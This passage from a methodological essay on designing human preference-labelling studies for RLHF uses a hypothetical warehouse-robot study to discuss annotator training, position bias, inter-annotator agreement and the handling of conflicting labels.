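These results need some caution because the significance tests treat each answer as independent evidence, although the 430 to 500 answers in most groups came from only nine or ten people. Screening may also have made the groups differ in more than their training. In the first training experiment, it removed 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group.

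Labels that follow the preference model more closely don't always produce a better reward. Labels from people trained on partial return led to worse policies than the control group's labels did, probably because too few of the random pairs had different end times, since adding 50 synthetic labels on such pairs improved the result. After regret training in the new game, the learned rewards improved even though the answers didn't change.

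Strict training may also produce labels that people don't believe in. Asked to rate from 1 to 7 how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, people trained on partial return averaged 4.2 and those trained on regret averaged 6.3. A team that wants to learn what people value should train annotators to understand the task but let them decide the difficult trade-offs themselves.

### What people think the robot can do

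Regret assumes that the agent will act perfectly from now on, but an annotator may expect otherwise. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one far from the edge. The short road is better for a perfect driver. If people choose it and the trained car then follows it imperfectly, the car may go over the edge.

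Their model replaces the best possible behaviour in the regret formula with the behaviour the annotator expects from the trained agent. Suppose policy A saves time worth 2 points each time it passes close to a shelf, and a collision loses 20 points. An annotator who expects the trained robot to collide on 5% of such passes values each one at $2 - 0.05 \times 20$, or +1. An annotator who expects collisions on 15% values it at −1. Two people who care equally about speed and safety can therefore watch the same safe pass and give opposite answers.

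Dandekar and colleagues also bound the damage from one mistaken belief. If the annotator misjudges the value of one action in one state by $\delta$, the trained policy's expected return $J$ satisfies

$$J_{\text{mistaken}} \ge J_{\text{ideal}} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight given to reward one step later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 1 point could cost up to 100. This is a worst case, and the proof assumes error-free labels on single steps and a policy that obeys every label. In simulations, it was often better for annotators not to assume perfect behaviour. A human study then found that priming people with different ideas of the agent's abilities changed their preferences significantly.

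The warehouse developers should give every annotator the same description of the robot and hide the policies' names. A label such as "early version" would lead annotators to expect an unreliable robot before the video starts. Practice pairs also shape expectations, so they should include both strong and weak robots.

### What the display can add

Lyu and colleagues built a labelling interface to address the difficulties they had found in their interviews. It marks important moments on the video, highlights unusual features of a recording, adjusts the order of the pairs, and monitors annotators' consistency. In a test, 42 people each labelled 105 pairs with either this interface or a conventional one. The new interface made labels significantly more consistent and the work less boring. It did not significantly increase mental load, but people took longer.

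Greater consistency doesn't prove that the labels were more accurate. If an interface highlights collisions, people may consistently give them more weight. The test also combined several aids, so it can't show which one helped.

For the warehouse, a modest version would mark every delivery, drop and near-collision on both timelines, without showing a score or highlighting one type of event over another. The developers should not copy the variable order, which would disrupt the balanced schedule. They should also not give annotators feedback on their consistency during the main task, because it could make repeated judgements look more reliable than they are.

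### A protocol for the warehouse study

Annotators read one written criterion before they start, and a short version stays on the screen:

> Which robot handled its orders better? Consider orders delivered, items dropped and how safely the robot drove. Count drops even if they look like bad luck. Ignore anything that might happen after the video ends.

The last two sentences bring the judgement closer to partial return. The criterion omits how many deliveries a near-collision is worth because developers who knew that could write the reward themselves. People will weigh deliveries and near-collisions differently. In the interviews by Lyu and colleagues, every participant put either safety or efficiency first.

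The two videos start, pause and rewind together and run at the same speed. Because both robots receive the same stream of orders, this synchronization makes each order appear on both sides at the same moment. The synchronized playback and the breaks in the timetable below are based on common sense rather than tested practice.

| Part of the session | Minutes per annotator |
|---|---|
| Consent, instructions and comprehension test | 15 |
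| Six practice pairs with feedback | 7.5 |
| 60 judgements in ten blocks | 75 |
| Six attention checks between blocks | 7.5 |
| Four short breaks between blocks | 15 |
| Total | 120 |

The software should not show any videos until the annotator has given consent. Knox and colleagues mistakenly failed to show participants the approved consent form and had to ask their ethics board for permission to use the data.

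The practice pairs come from streams outside the main 40. Feedback should correct missed events and misunderstandings of the criterion, but not tell people how to trade speed against safety. The comprehension test can be modelled on the one in the delivery study, which asked factual questions and whether hitting a roadblock could ever be a good choice (the correct answer was yes). The test should come before the main task, so that nobody spends 75 minutes on judgements the developers then discard.

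Screening can remove much of a sample. Knox and colleagues excluded 93 of 143 people, 58 for low scores on the comprehension test and 35 for preferring at least once to hit a sheep. They chose the pass mark after looking at the distribution of scores, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did the same. Researchers who do this could choose a threshold that improves their results, even unintentionally, so the warehouse developers should write down their exclusion rules before the first session.

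Excluding an annotator for a single mistake is also harsh. Suppose each of six attention checks pairs a robot that never moves with one that delivers everything. A careful person who misclicks 2% of the time has an 11% chance of failing at least one check, but only a 0.6% chance of failing two or more. Someone who clicks left or right at random fails two or more 89% of the time. Excluding people after two failures is therefore reasonable. A replacement should judge the same 60 pairs to keep the schedule balanced, and the developers should report how many people they excluded and why.

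Both delivery studies set pay at $15 an hour, based on the median time in a pilot. At that rate, the two-hour warehouse session costs $30 per person, or $180 for six. Excluded annotators and their replacements should receive the full amount too.

### How each answer enters the loss

Annotators choose between "left", "right", "equal" and "cannot tell". The first two enter the loss as a preference for one policy's episode, and "equal" enters as a tie ($\mu = 0.5$), which pulls the two scores together. If the model gives A's episode a 73% chance of being preferred, a tie reduces the score difference with a gradient of $0.73 - 0.5 = 0.23$. The loss excludes "cannot tell" answers, practice pairs and attention checks.

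The last two answers need separate buttons because an annotator who sees two equally good robots has given useful information, whereas one whose view was blocked by a shelf has not. Suppose 40 judgements of A against C give 24 for A, 8 for C and 8 "cannot tell". Leaving out the "cannot tell" answers gives A 75% of the preferences and a score difference of 1.10. Treating them as ties gives A 70% and a difference of 0.85, which shrinks the gap by almost a quarter even though those annotators did not judge A and C to be equal.

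In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' training and wording experiments with the original delivery game, people chose "can't tell" for 0.6% to 5.4% of pairs. At the upper rate, the warehouse would lose about 19 of its 360 judgements. The developers should still log these answers and watch the videos for those pairs. If most involve near-collisions that the camera doesn't show clearly, leaving them out removes safety evidence the reward model needs. In that case, a better camera angle would help more than extra labels.

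## Measuring and controlling position bias

An answer of "left" is misleading if the annotator chose the left-hand video partly because of its position. Position bias can favour either side when two videos play at once. It can also favour the first or second clip when they play in turn, perhaps because people remember the later one better.

If the first clip always appears on the left, a team can't tell side bias from order bias. It should vary side and order separately, so that each of the four combinations gets 10 of a pairing's 40 pairs. The warehouse videos play at the same time, so the developers need to control only the sides.

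### What studies of people have found

Some crowd workers almost always choose the same side. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) gives left and right counts for workers whom its statistical method flagged as biased. In 8,000 judgements of which of two texts was harder to read, the method flagged only 6 of 346 workers. One had chosen left 19 times out of 22, and another had chosen right 19 times out of 23. In comparisons based on a single reference image, it flagged 20 workers, 13 of whom had chosen left every time, including one who gave 96 answers. One of the six flags in the text task is unconvincing, because the worker had given only five answers, all "left", and an unbiased person gives five identical answers one time in 16.

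Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, used a larger version of the same reading data, with 13,856 comparisons by 624 workers. Their model, factorBT, assumes that worker $k$ really compares the two texts with probability $q_k$ and otherwise reacts to something irrelevant, such as the side. If side is the only irrelevant feature, the probability of answering "left" is

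$$P_k(\text{left}) = q_k\,\sigma(R_{\text{left}} - R_{\text{right}}) + (1-q_k)\,\sigma(r_k), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r_k$ measures the worker's pull towards the left. FactorBT ranked the texts more accurately than four older models, and Bugakova and colleagues conclude that the data contained position bias. This evidence is indirect, because a more flexible model can also do better for other reasons. They then added simulated workers who always chose the first text, until these were as numerous as the real ones, and only factorBT's accuracy held steady. That test shows how well the model copes with such workers, not how common they are. In another test, on search results, half the simulated workers always chose left and half always chose one search engine. There an older model that ignores position was more stable than factorBT.

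Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested people for position bias in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. For each of 25 questions, three crowd workers compared 15 pairs of written answers in both orders. On average, workers chose the position they favoured more both times in 20% of pairs, which is better than the 25% or so expected from random clicking. This figure alone doesn't show whether they were biased, because that depends on how often they chose the other position twice. If that also happened in 20% of pairs, they were inconsistent but had no overall bias, whereas 5% would mean a strong bias.

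Raw counts are just as hard to interpret when a team hasn't controlled each item's position. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that people preferred the second of two chatbot answers in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Recency could explain the gap, or stronger chatbots may have written more of the second answers. Separate helpfulness ratings also favoured the second answer, by 39.3% to 33.9%, which fits the second explanation. However, annotators saw both answers while rating them, so the order may have influenced the ratings too.

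No published study appears to have measured position bias in people who compare videos of agents. The closest is *PlaylistEval* (2026), in which three annotators chose between two written answers about long videos, with the intended answer in a random position, and favoured neither position. Studies of agent videos tend to guard against the bias instead. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021) had 60 people judge pairs of game videos side by side, and *Navigates Like Me* (2023) randomised the order of the two videos in each trial.

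Existing data might fill this gap. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) includes 3,049 human comparisons of Minecraft videos, each answered "left", "right" or "draw". The released data also includes answers from workers who were excluded from the paper's own analysis, for example for giving the same answer to every task. Anyone could estimate the bias from these files if the same agents appeared on both sides often enough.

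### A side term in the Bradley-Terry model

Let $x$ be 1 if episode 1 is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. Position bias then adds one term to the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P(e_1 \succ e_2)}{P(e_2 \succ e_1)} = \hat R(e_1) - \hat R(e_2) + b\,x$$

A positive $b$ is a bias towards the left. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) makes an equivalent correction to language models' choices by multiplying the odds of the first position by a constant. The table shows the effect of $b = 0.5$.

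| Where A's episode appears | A wins if it is better by 1 point | A wins if the episodes are equal |
|---|---|---|
| No bias, either side | 73% | 50% |
| Always left | 82% | 62% |
| Always right | 62% | 38% |
| Left in half the pairs | 72% | 50% |

If episode A is always on the left, a model without a side term learns a gap of 1.5 points where the true gap is 1, and a gap of 0.5 where the episodes are equal. Balancing the sides removes this false advantage but leaves some noise. With a true gap of 1, the better episode still loses 38% of the time when it is on the right. Its average win rate across both sides is 72%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.94, so the model slightly underestimates the true gap.

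Fitting $b$ along with the scores restores the gap to 1. For a single pairing, this takes about 8% more labels than an unbiased study would need for the same precision. With a bias of 2, it would take 2.7 times as many. The fit also needs labels from both left-right placements, because if A is always on the left of C, a gap of 1 with a bias of 0.5 predicts the same answers as a gap of 1.5 with no bias. Once the reward model is fitted, the developers discard $b$ because it describes the annotators, not the robots.

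The side term and factorBT differ most in their predictions for obvious pairs. Suppose the better episode leads by 5 points and is on the right. With a left bias of 0.5, the side term predicts that annotators choose it 99% of the time. If an annotator clicks "left" without looking in 20% of pairs, factorBT predicts 79%. The warehouse's attention checks can reveal this inattention if the better robot is on the right in three of the six. If it were always on the left, someone who always clicked "left" would pass every check.

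### Random sides, exact balance and swapped repeats

The simplest control is to toss a coin for each pair to decide which episode goes in which position. With 40 tosses per pairing, any one pairing has a 27% chance of a 24–16 split or worse, and there is an 85% chance that at least one of the six pairings will have one. The effect is small compared with the noise from having only 40 labels. With equal episodes and a bias of 0.5, a 24–16 split gives A 52.4% of the wins instead of 50%, while the standard error is about 8 percentage points.

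Exact balancing avoids even this small error and takes no extra annotator time. A goes on the left in 20 of its 40 pairs with C, and every other pairing is split the same way. The developers should also balance sides within each annotator's share. Each annotator gives six or seven first labels per pairing, which can split 3–3 or 4–3. Four annotators give seven, so A is on the left four times for two of them, and C is on the left four times for the other two.

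Research on language-model judges suggests that varying the order matters more than balancing it perfectly. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) had six models grade texts ten times each, with the possible grades listed in one fixed order, in random orders, or in a balanced set of orders. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, average grades from balanced orders matched human ratings better than those from the fixed order in 8 and were never detectably worse. Balanced and random orders were statistically indistinguishable in 10 combinations, and balanced orders did slightly better in the other two. The experiment varied the order of a list of grades, not the sides on which two episodes appeared, so it supports only the general comparison.

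Randomising and balancing the sides on which episodes appear keeps position bias from favouring one policy. Repeating a pair with the sides swapped measures the bias, because a difference in quality can't explain choosing the same side both times. Liusie and colleagues call a set of comparisons symmetric if it includes every chosen pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would then choose the first position half the time, however much the items differ in quality.

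To keep the whole warehouse study balanced, the developers choose 20 pairs from each pairing to repeat with the sides swapped. For A and C, they choose 10 pairs in which A was originally on the left and 10 in which it was on the right. Including the repeats, A is on the left in 30 of the pairing's 60 judgements.

### Exchanging columns afterwards repairs nothing

If A was always shown on the left, swapping the two columns in half the rows of the finished dataset does not remove position bias. A row that read "A, C, first preferred" becomes "C, A, second preferred", but both versions record that the annotator chose A and contribute $-\log P(A \succ C)$ to the loss. If A won 62% of pairs of equal quality because of its position, it still wins 62% after the swap. Nobody saw C on the left, so the data can't show what people would have chosen in that arrangement.

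If the column order is the only record of which side each episode appeared on, shuffling the columns destroys the information needed to estimate the side term.

Exchanging columns is useful for models that read both items together and output a choice. Such a model can develop its own bias toward the first input, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained one on flipped copies of their pairs partly to reduce this. The warehouse reward model scores each episode separately, so it can't develop this bias.

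### Testing the 120 swapped repeats

Hypothetically, both answers might choose the same episode in 88 of the 120 swapped repeats. If both answers are "left" in another 22 and "right" in the remaining 10, the preferred episode changed with the sides in those 32 repeats.

The 88 consistent repeats don't enter the test, although they matter for measuring agreement. If annotators have no position bias, a change of episode should produce "left" twice as often as "right" twice. The 32 changes then behave like tosses of a fair coin:

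$$z = \frac{22-10}{\sqrt{22+10}} = 2.12$$

This approximation gives a two-sided p-value of 0.034, but an exact binomial test gives 0.050, so the evidence for a left bias is borderline. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) applies a two-sided binomial test to language models' choices in both orders. It also reports how often models that chose the same position in both orders chose the first, which Koo and colleagues do not report for humans.

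The test depends on A and C each appearing on the left in half of the first showings. Suppose A was always on the left at first, and annotators came to care more about safety as the session went on. Many would choose A in the first showing and C in the second, when C was on the left. They would have chosen the left side both times, so their change of mind would look like position bias.

The two counts also give the size of the bias. If A's score exceeds C's by $d$ and A is first on the left, then

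$$\frac{P(\text{left twice})}{P(\text{right twice})} = \frac{\sigma(d+b)\,\sigma(b-d)}{\sigma(-d-b)\,\sigma(d-b)} = e^{d+b}\,e^{b-d} = e^{2b}$$

The difference in quality cancels, so the estimate is $b = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(22/10) = 0.39$, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.77. Between two equal episodes, the one on the left would win about 60% of the time, but anything from 51% to 68% is plausible.

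Cancelling out the effect of the pair's quality makes the test more sensitive. Of the 240 answers in the repeated pairs, 132 (55%) were "left". If the same 132 "left" answers had come from 240 different pairs, $z$ would be only 1.5.

The developers should check whether one annotator caused the 0.39 before treating it as a general tendency. Each annotator gives 20 of the first labels in the repeated pairs and 20 of the second. If two different people label each repeated pair, an annotator who always clicks "left" takes part in 40 repeats, and the other person chooses left in about half of them. That annotator alone would produce about 20 repeats labeled "left" twice and none labeled "right" twice.

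### How small a bias 360 judgements can reveal

If all 360 judgements were of different pairs, the share of "left" answers from unbiased annotators would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/360}$, or 2.6 percentage points. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true share must be about 57.4%, or 2.8 standard errors from half. When episodes differ by 1 point, that share corresponds to a side term of about 0.38. A side term of 0.5 would raise the share to about 60%, which the study would detect about 96% of the time.

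The swapped repeats also reduce the standard error, because a consistent annotator chooses "left" exactly once per repeated pair. With 32 changes among 120 repeats, the standard error falls to 2.2 points and the smallest detectable share of "left" choices falls to about 56%. This sample is too small to detect much weaker biases. A side term of 0.1 moves the share only to 52%, and detecting it would take about 5,000 judgements of different pairs. With balanced sides, a bias that small would hardly affect the scores.

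Individual annotators are harder to assess. Each gives 60 judgements, and testing six people at the usual 5% level has a 26% chance of flagging at least one unbiased person. To keep that chance near 5%, the developers should flag someone only for choosing the same side at least 41 times. Simulations by Bugakova and colleagues are another reason for caution. With about 40 answers from each of 100 artificial workers, the workers' estimated reactions to irrelevant features had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the true ones.

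### Who should judge the swapped pair

If the same person judges the pair again, differences in taste between people can't explain a change of answer. But the person may remember the pair, particularly if a robot dropped something, and repeat the earlier choice to be consistent. This would make a real bias harder to detect. If memory prevented half of the 32 changes in each direction, the counts would be 11 and 5. The estimated bias would still be 0.39, but $z$ would fall to 1.5.

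A rater's state can also change during a session. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether such changes systematically distort preference labels. For instance, a tired rater might favor one side more, so a pair repeated late in the session could show more bias than the session average.

A different annotator has no memory of the pair but may disagree with the first. In *WorldJen* (2026), seven annotators compared videos from six generative models, with random sides, and agreed 66.9% of the time on average. At that rate, the second annotator would choose the other episode in about 40 of the 120 warehouse repeats. If "left" twice still outnumbered "right" twice by 12, the counts would be 26 and 14, and $z$ would be 1.9. Strong disagreements also pull the estimate of $b$ towards 0. Two annotators with opposite tastes choose different episodes regardless of side, and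 with balanced first showings, these differences divide evenly between "left" twice and "right" twice.

For the warehouse, a different annotator is the better choice. Its sessions include only 75 minutes of judging, so the same annotator would have little time to forget the first judgment, and a second person's label also shows how far the preference is shared. A team that mainly wants to test its display could instead bring the same people back after a week or more.

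The developers then have to decide what to do with a bias of about 0.39. They could drop the annotators responsible for it. *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (2026) randomises sides, tests each annotator for a preference for left or right, and removes every judgement by those who show one before fitting the Bradley-Terry model. Bugakova and colleagues object to this kind of filtering because it discards good labels from people who fall back on a side only when tired or confused.

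Removing one warehouse annotator would discard a sixth of the data and unbalance the schedule. Unless someone fails the attention checks, the developers should keep all the labels and fit one side term for the whole group. They should then refit the model without the term. Because the sides are balanced, the ranking of the four policies should barely change. If it does change, they should first check whether the log recorded the sides correctly.

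## What a second label is worth

The 120 swapped repeats take 2.5 of the study's 7.5 hours. In the hypothetical results, the two answers were for the same episode in 88 repeats and for different episodes in 32. The developers have already used these counts to test for position bias. The counts also help them estimate how reliable a single label is and how well any reward model could predict one.

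### Two people, or one person twice

Agreement between annotators is different from an annotator's agreement with their own earlier answer. In an extreme case, annotators 1 to 3 always choose the faster policy A over C, and annotators 4 to 6 always choose C. Each annotator gives the same answer when judging the pair again, so self-agreement is 100%. Two different annotators agree only 40% of the time, because each person agrees with two of the other five. If all six were guessing, both figures would be 50%.

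When labellers disagree because they are guessing, a better camera angle or more labels might help. More careful labelling won't resolve a conflict of tastes, so the developers have to decide whose taste the reward should reflect.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports how well people who rated the similarity of two texts agreed with themselves and with each other. When annotators saw a pair again after a long delay, with the texts in reverse order, their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Different annotators agreed well about similarity of form but less well about similarity of meaning, so a person's ratings can be stable even when other people disagree with them.

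The warehouse study gives each repeat to a different person, so its 88 matches measure agreement between annotators. To measure self-agreement as well, the developers could ask each annotator to rejudge ten of their own pairs a week later, which would take 12.5 minutes per person. An estimate from 60 of these repeats would be uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to tell 73% from 90% but not 73% from 80%.

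### Raw agreement and kappa

Both labels favour the same episode in 88 of the 120 repeated pairs, a raw agreement of 73%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.733 \times 0.267/120}$, or 4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of 65% to 81%. Because the sides were swapped, a left bias of 0.39 would lower agreement by less than two points.

Cohen's kappa, which the audit of model-written labels used earlier, corrects for agreement by chance. If both answers are equally common, chance agreement is 50% and

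$$\kappa = \frac{0.733 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.47$$

with an interval from about 0.31 to 0.62.

Kappa can be low even when people usually agree, if one answer is rare. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare pairs of actions by AI agents that handle private information. Annotators agreed on which response was better 78.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.606. They also judged whether each response left out something relevant, and agreed 75.8% of the time, but with a kappa of only 0.120. They marked just 16.5% of responses as leaving something out, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree 72% of the time. The agreement figures may be somewhat high, because annotators could revise their answers after reading an automatic summary of the two responses.

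The way developers name the answers in a preference study can create the same problem. Suppose that in 20 repeats of A against D, both annotators choose A in 17 and disagree in 3, for 85% agreement. If the answers are "A" and "D", then A makes up 92.5% of the answers, chance agreement is 86%, and kappa is slightly below 0. If the developers instead number the two episodes at random in each pair, chance agreement is 50% and the same labels give a kappa of 0.70. Random numbering suits a reward model, which isn't given the policies' names. The developers should report raw agreement alongside kappa and explain how they counted ties.

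### How often people stand by a choice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) includes a small retest of pairwise preferences over chatbot answers. Participants compared two answers to one of their own questions, where only one answer drew on stored facts about them. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. The intervals below are calculated from the published counts.

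| First answer | Same response preferred again | Share | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 59% | 41% to 77% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 74% | 61% to 87% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% | 57% to 79% |

Stronger preferences were more stable, as one would expect, but the 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points. The true uncertainty is greater, because these intervals treat the answers as independent even though they came from only ten people. Some of the 24 changes may not have been reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same", and a switch to that answer counted as a change.

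Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that differences in taste explain the warehouse's 73%. If people changed their minds about robots as often as these participants did about chatbot answers, that alone could produce the figure.

### What 73% agreement implies about accuracy

For a preference, a label can count as correct if it matches the answer that most annotators would give. Suppose every label is correct with the same probability $a$, and errors are independent. Two labels then agree when both are correct or both are wrong:

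$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.733, \qquad a = \frac{1+\sqrt{2 \times 0.733 - 1}}{2} = 0.84$$

A single label would be correct 84% of the time, even though two labels agree only 73% of the time. Sampling error in the agreement rate makes any accuracy from 78% to 90% plausible.

Error rates probably differ between pairs, since a comparison with policy D is more often obvious than one between A and C. Let $q$ be the probability that a random annotator gives the majority's answer on a particular pair, so $q$ lies between 0.5 and 1. The best possible reward model always predicts the majority's answer, so its expected score on single labels is the average of $q$, written $E[q]$.

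To find limits on that score, let $m = 2q - 1$, which lies between 0 and 1. The agreement rate fixes the average of $m^2$ at $2 \times 0.733 - 1 = 0.467$. Since $m^2$ is never larger than $m$, the average of $m$ is at least 0.467. Since a variance can't be negative, the average of $m$ is at most $\sqrt{0.467} = 0.683$. Converting back to $q$ gives

$$0.73 \le E[q] \le 0.84$$

The upper limit applies if all pairs are equally hard, and the lower limit applies if annotators are unanimous on 47% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. In the latter case, the model gets all of the 47% right and half of the other 53%, for an accuracy of 73%.

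This result is a form of Cover and Hart's inequality, which *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) uses to study attacks that identify the websites a person visits. The inequality concerns a classifier that copies the label of the most similar known example. With unlimited data, that example is practically identical to the new one, so the classifier's error rate equals the rate at which two labels of one item disagree.

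Agreement between annotators is closer to a lower bound on a model's best possible score than to the upper limit people sometimes take it for. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites work by Richie and colleagues in which models scored 67% on a task where humans scored 57%. The retest study describes its reward model's 72.8% accuracy as approaching the 73.9% consistency of strong preferences. If none of the changed answers were ties, that consistency would be compatible with a best possible score of up to 85%, so the model might still have considerable room to improve.

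Estimating each pair's difficulty from its own two labels makes the best score too high, because even a pair on which everyone guesses gets matching labels half the time. Counting the 88 matching pairs as unanimous and the other 32 as evenly split gives a best score of 87%, which is above the upper limit. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) examines this kind of bias in emotion labels, where each item also has few annotations. A third label on every pair would make the 73% agreement rate more precise but wouldn't narrow the theoretical range, because the chance that three labels all match depends on the same average of $q(1-q)$. Narrowing the range requires at least four labels per pair.

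The limits assume that the two labels are independent, come from the same pool of annotators and contain no ties, and that the test pairs are about as hard as the repeated ones. They also assume that the reward model doesn't take the annotator's identity as input, since a model that used annotator 4's identity to predict their preferences could do better than 84%.

The most doubtful assumption is that annotators make errors independently. If the camera hides a near-collision, both annotators will miss it and agree for a bad reason. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves an upper limit on annotators' average accuracy that holds even if their correct answers are positively correlated. With six annotators and 73% agreement, the limit is 88%. There is no corresponding lower limit, so if annotators share mistakes, their accuracy could be far below what their agreement suggests.

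### A repeat or a new pair

Supporters of quick labels would spend the 120 repeats on new pairs, for wider coverage. For the ranking, the developers can calculate what repeating costs. If A and C are equally good, kappa is also the correlation between two labels of the same pair. Two such labels are then worth

$$\frac{2}{1+\kappa} = \frac{2}{1.47} = 1.36$$

labels on different pairs. The second label adds 0.36 of a new pair, so the 120 repeats are worth about 44 new pairs. Recording 120 genuinely new within-stream pairs would take 20 more streams, or 80 minutes of simulated time, and no more work from annotators than the repeats do.

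The best-known direct test is an older one on text. In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) compared different ways of using 12,000 labels, drawn from existing datasets, on four language tasks. In one design, they labelled 12,000 items once each. In another, they labelled 4,000 items three times each and took the majority vote. In a third, they labelled 10,000 items once each, trained a model, and added two more labels for each of the 1,000 items the model fitted worst. The table gives average scores across the models they trained.

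| Task | 12,000 items, one label each | 4,000 items, three labels each | One label each, worst-fitting 1,000 relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Logical relation between sentences | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 |

Single labels beat triple labels in all 11 combinations of task and model. Targeted relabelling did slightly better than single labels, but its gains of 0.1 to 0.7 points were smaller than the typical variation between training runs. The targeting seems to matter, because when Chen and colleagues chose the 1,000 items at random for one of the models, that model scored lower on every task than it did with single labels.

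These tasks have an accepted right answer, but a preference between a fast robot and a careful one may not. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which single labels were better only when annotation quality was above a certain threshold. No newer study seems to have repeated the comparison on preference labels with a fixed budget, and the closest evidence is mixed. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) trained search systems with a fixed number of labels and got better rankings from one relevant passage for each of many queries than from several passages for fewer queries. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding 12 million unfiltered preference pairs to a reward model's training data led to almost no improvement, whereas 290,000 carefully selected pairs were enough to beat the previous best open model. That result favours quality over volume, but selecting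 pairs carefully is different from collecting a second label for each pair.

Repeats also provide information that new pairs can't. If annotators choose A in 30 of 60 single-label comparisons with C, they may be guessing, or they may clearly prefer A on half the streams and C on the other half. Repeats distinguish these cases, because guessing gives 50% agreement and clear preferences give nearly 100%. Repeats can also reveal an unclear criterion. If the faster robot had more near-collisions in 25 of the 32 conflicting pairs, the annotators probably lack guidance on how to weigh speed against safety.

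Second labels are most useful in a small first study, because its developers can still change the question or the display. The precision of the agreement estimate depends on the number of repeats, not the size of the dataset, so a later study with 10,000 judgements could measure agreement equally well by using about 1% of them for repeats.

### When two labels conflict

The 32 conflicting pairs each have one vote for A and one for C, so neither label has a majority. The simplest solution is to keep both labels as separate rows in the training data. In the loss, the two rows have the same effect as one tie with double weight.

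This treatment allows for the fact that most disagreements are not mistakes, at least in text. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had compared the same chatbot answers. People's preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In samples of these pairs, factors such as taste in style or an unclear request influenced over 75% of the disagreements. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% of disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other.

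Zhang and colleagues also compared reward models trained on every label with models trained on the majority's choice. Accuracy was almost the same, at 64.8% for all labels and 66.3% for majority labels in one dataset, and 67.8% and 68.3% in the other. But training on majority labels made the models more confident than the annotators were. On pairs that most annotators in the first dataset called a tie, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred answer a 66% chance of winning, compared with 58% for the model trained on all labels.

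Keeping both labels has a drawback. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between scores. The model therefore can't distinguish a pair of nearly identical robots from a pair of very different robots that divide the annotators. The paper's alternative gives each item a variance as well as an average score. Comparisons alone can't determine both, since doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves the predictions unchanged. The paper solves this with extra labels that record whether each item is above a low and a high standard of quality. This method is too elaborate for 240 pairs, but developers who save both labels can try it later.

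A third judgement on each conflicting pair would take 40 minutes in total. Its value depends on why the first two annotators disagreed. If every label has an 84% chance of being correct, so does the deciding vote. If the annotators were guessing, the deciding vote is also a guess, and recording only the winner makes it look like a clear preference. Keeping all three labels avoids this, since a 2–1 split on its own supports a score gap of only 0.69. Tamber and colleagues collected at least two judgements per training pair and asked for more when there was no clear majority. They then showed a language-model judge all the labels, including the minority ones, and the annotators' written reasons.

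Logs of how annotators view episodes may help identify pairs that need a second label. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who went back and forth at least twice between two written answers disagreed with others more often. Repeatedly rewinding warehouse episodes might also be a sign of disagreement, though nobody has tested this.

Deletion is the most harmful option. If the developers drop every pair whose labels conflict, the Bradley-Terry model implies the following results.

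| True score gap | Pairs that survive | Better episode's share of surviving labels | Gap the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 61% | 88% | 2 |
| 3 | 91% | 99.8% | 6 |

Deleting pairs whose two labels disagree removes half of the closest pairs but only 9% of the clearest ones, and it doubles every gap among the pairs that remain. Only half of the warehouse pairs have a second label, so the other half would keep their original gaps and the two halves of the data would be inconsistent. The deleted pairs may also be the most useful, because Yang and colleagues got better results from labelling pairs with small predicted differences.

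Filtering by strength of preference has a similar effect. After its retest, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the 291 "much better" judgements out of 673 that expressed any preference. Its 72.8% accuracy therefore applies to clear cases, and accuracy on ordinary pairs would probably be lower.

For the warehouse, the developers should train on both labels and watch the videos of all 32 conflicting pairs. Third judgements are most useful for pairs they set aside to test the reward model, where a more reliable answer matters more than another training label.

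### Circular triples as a further check

The 240 first labels also allow a consistency check without repeats. Each stream has four policies, which form four groups of three, so there are 160 triples. A triple is circular if its three answers form a cycle. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of them circular, so random answers would make 25% of the triples circular, or 40 triples, with a 95% range of about 29 to 51.

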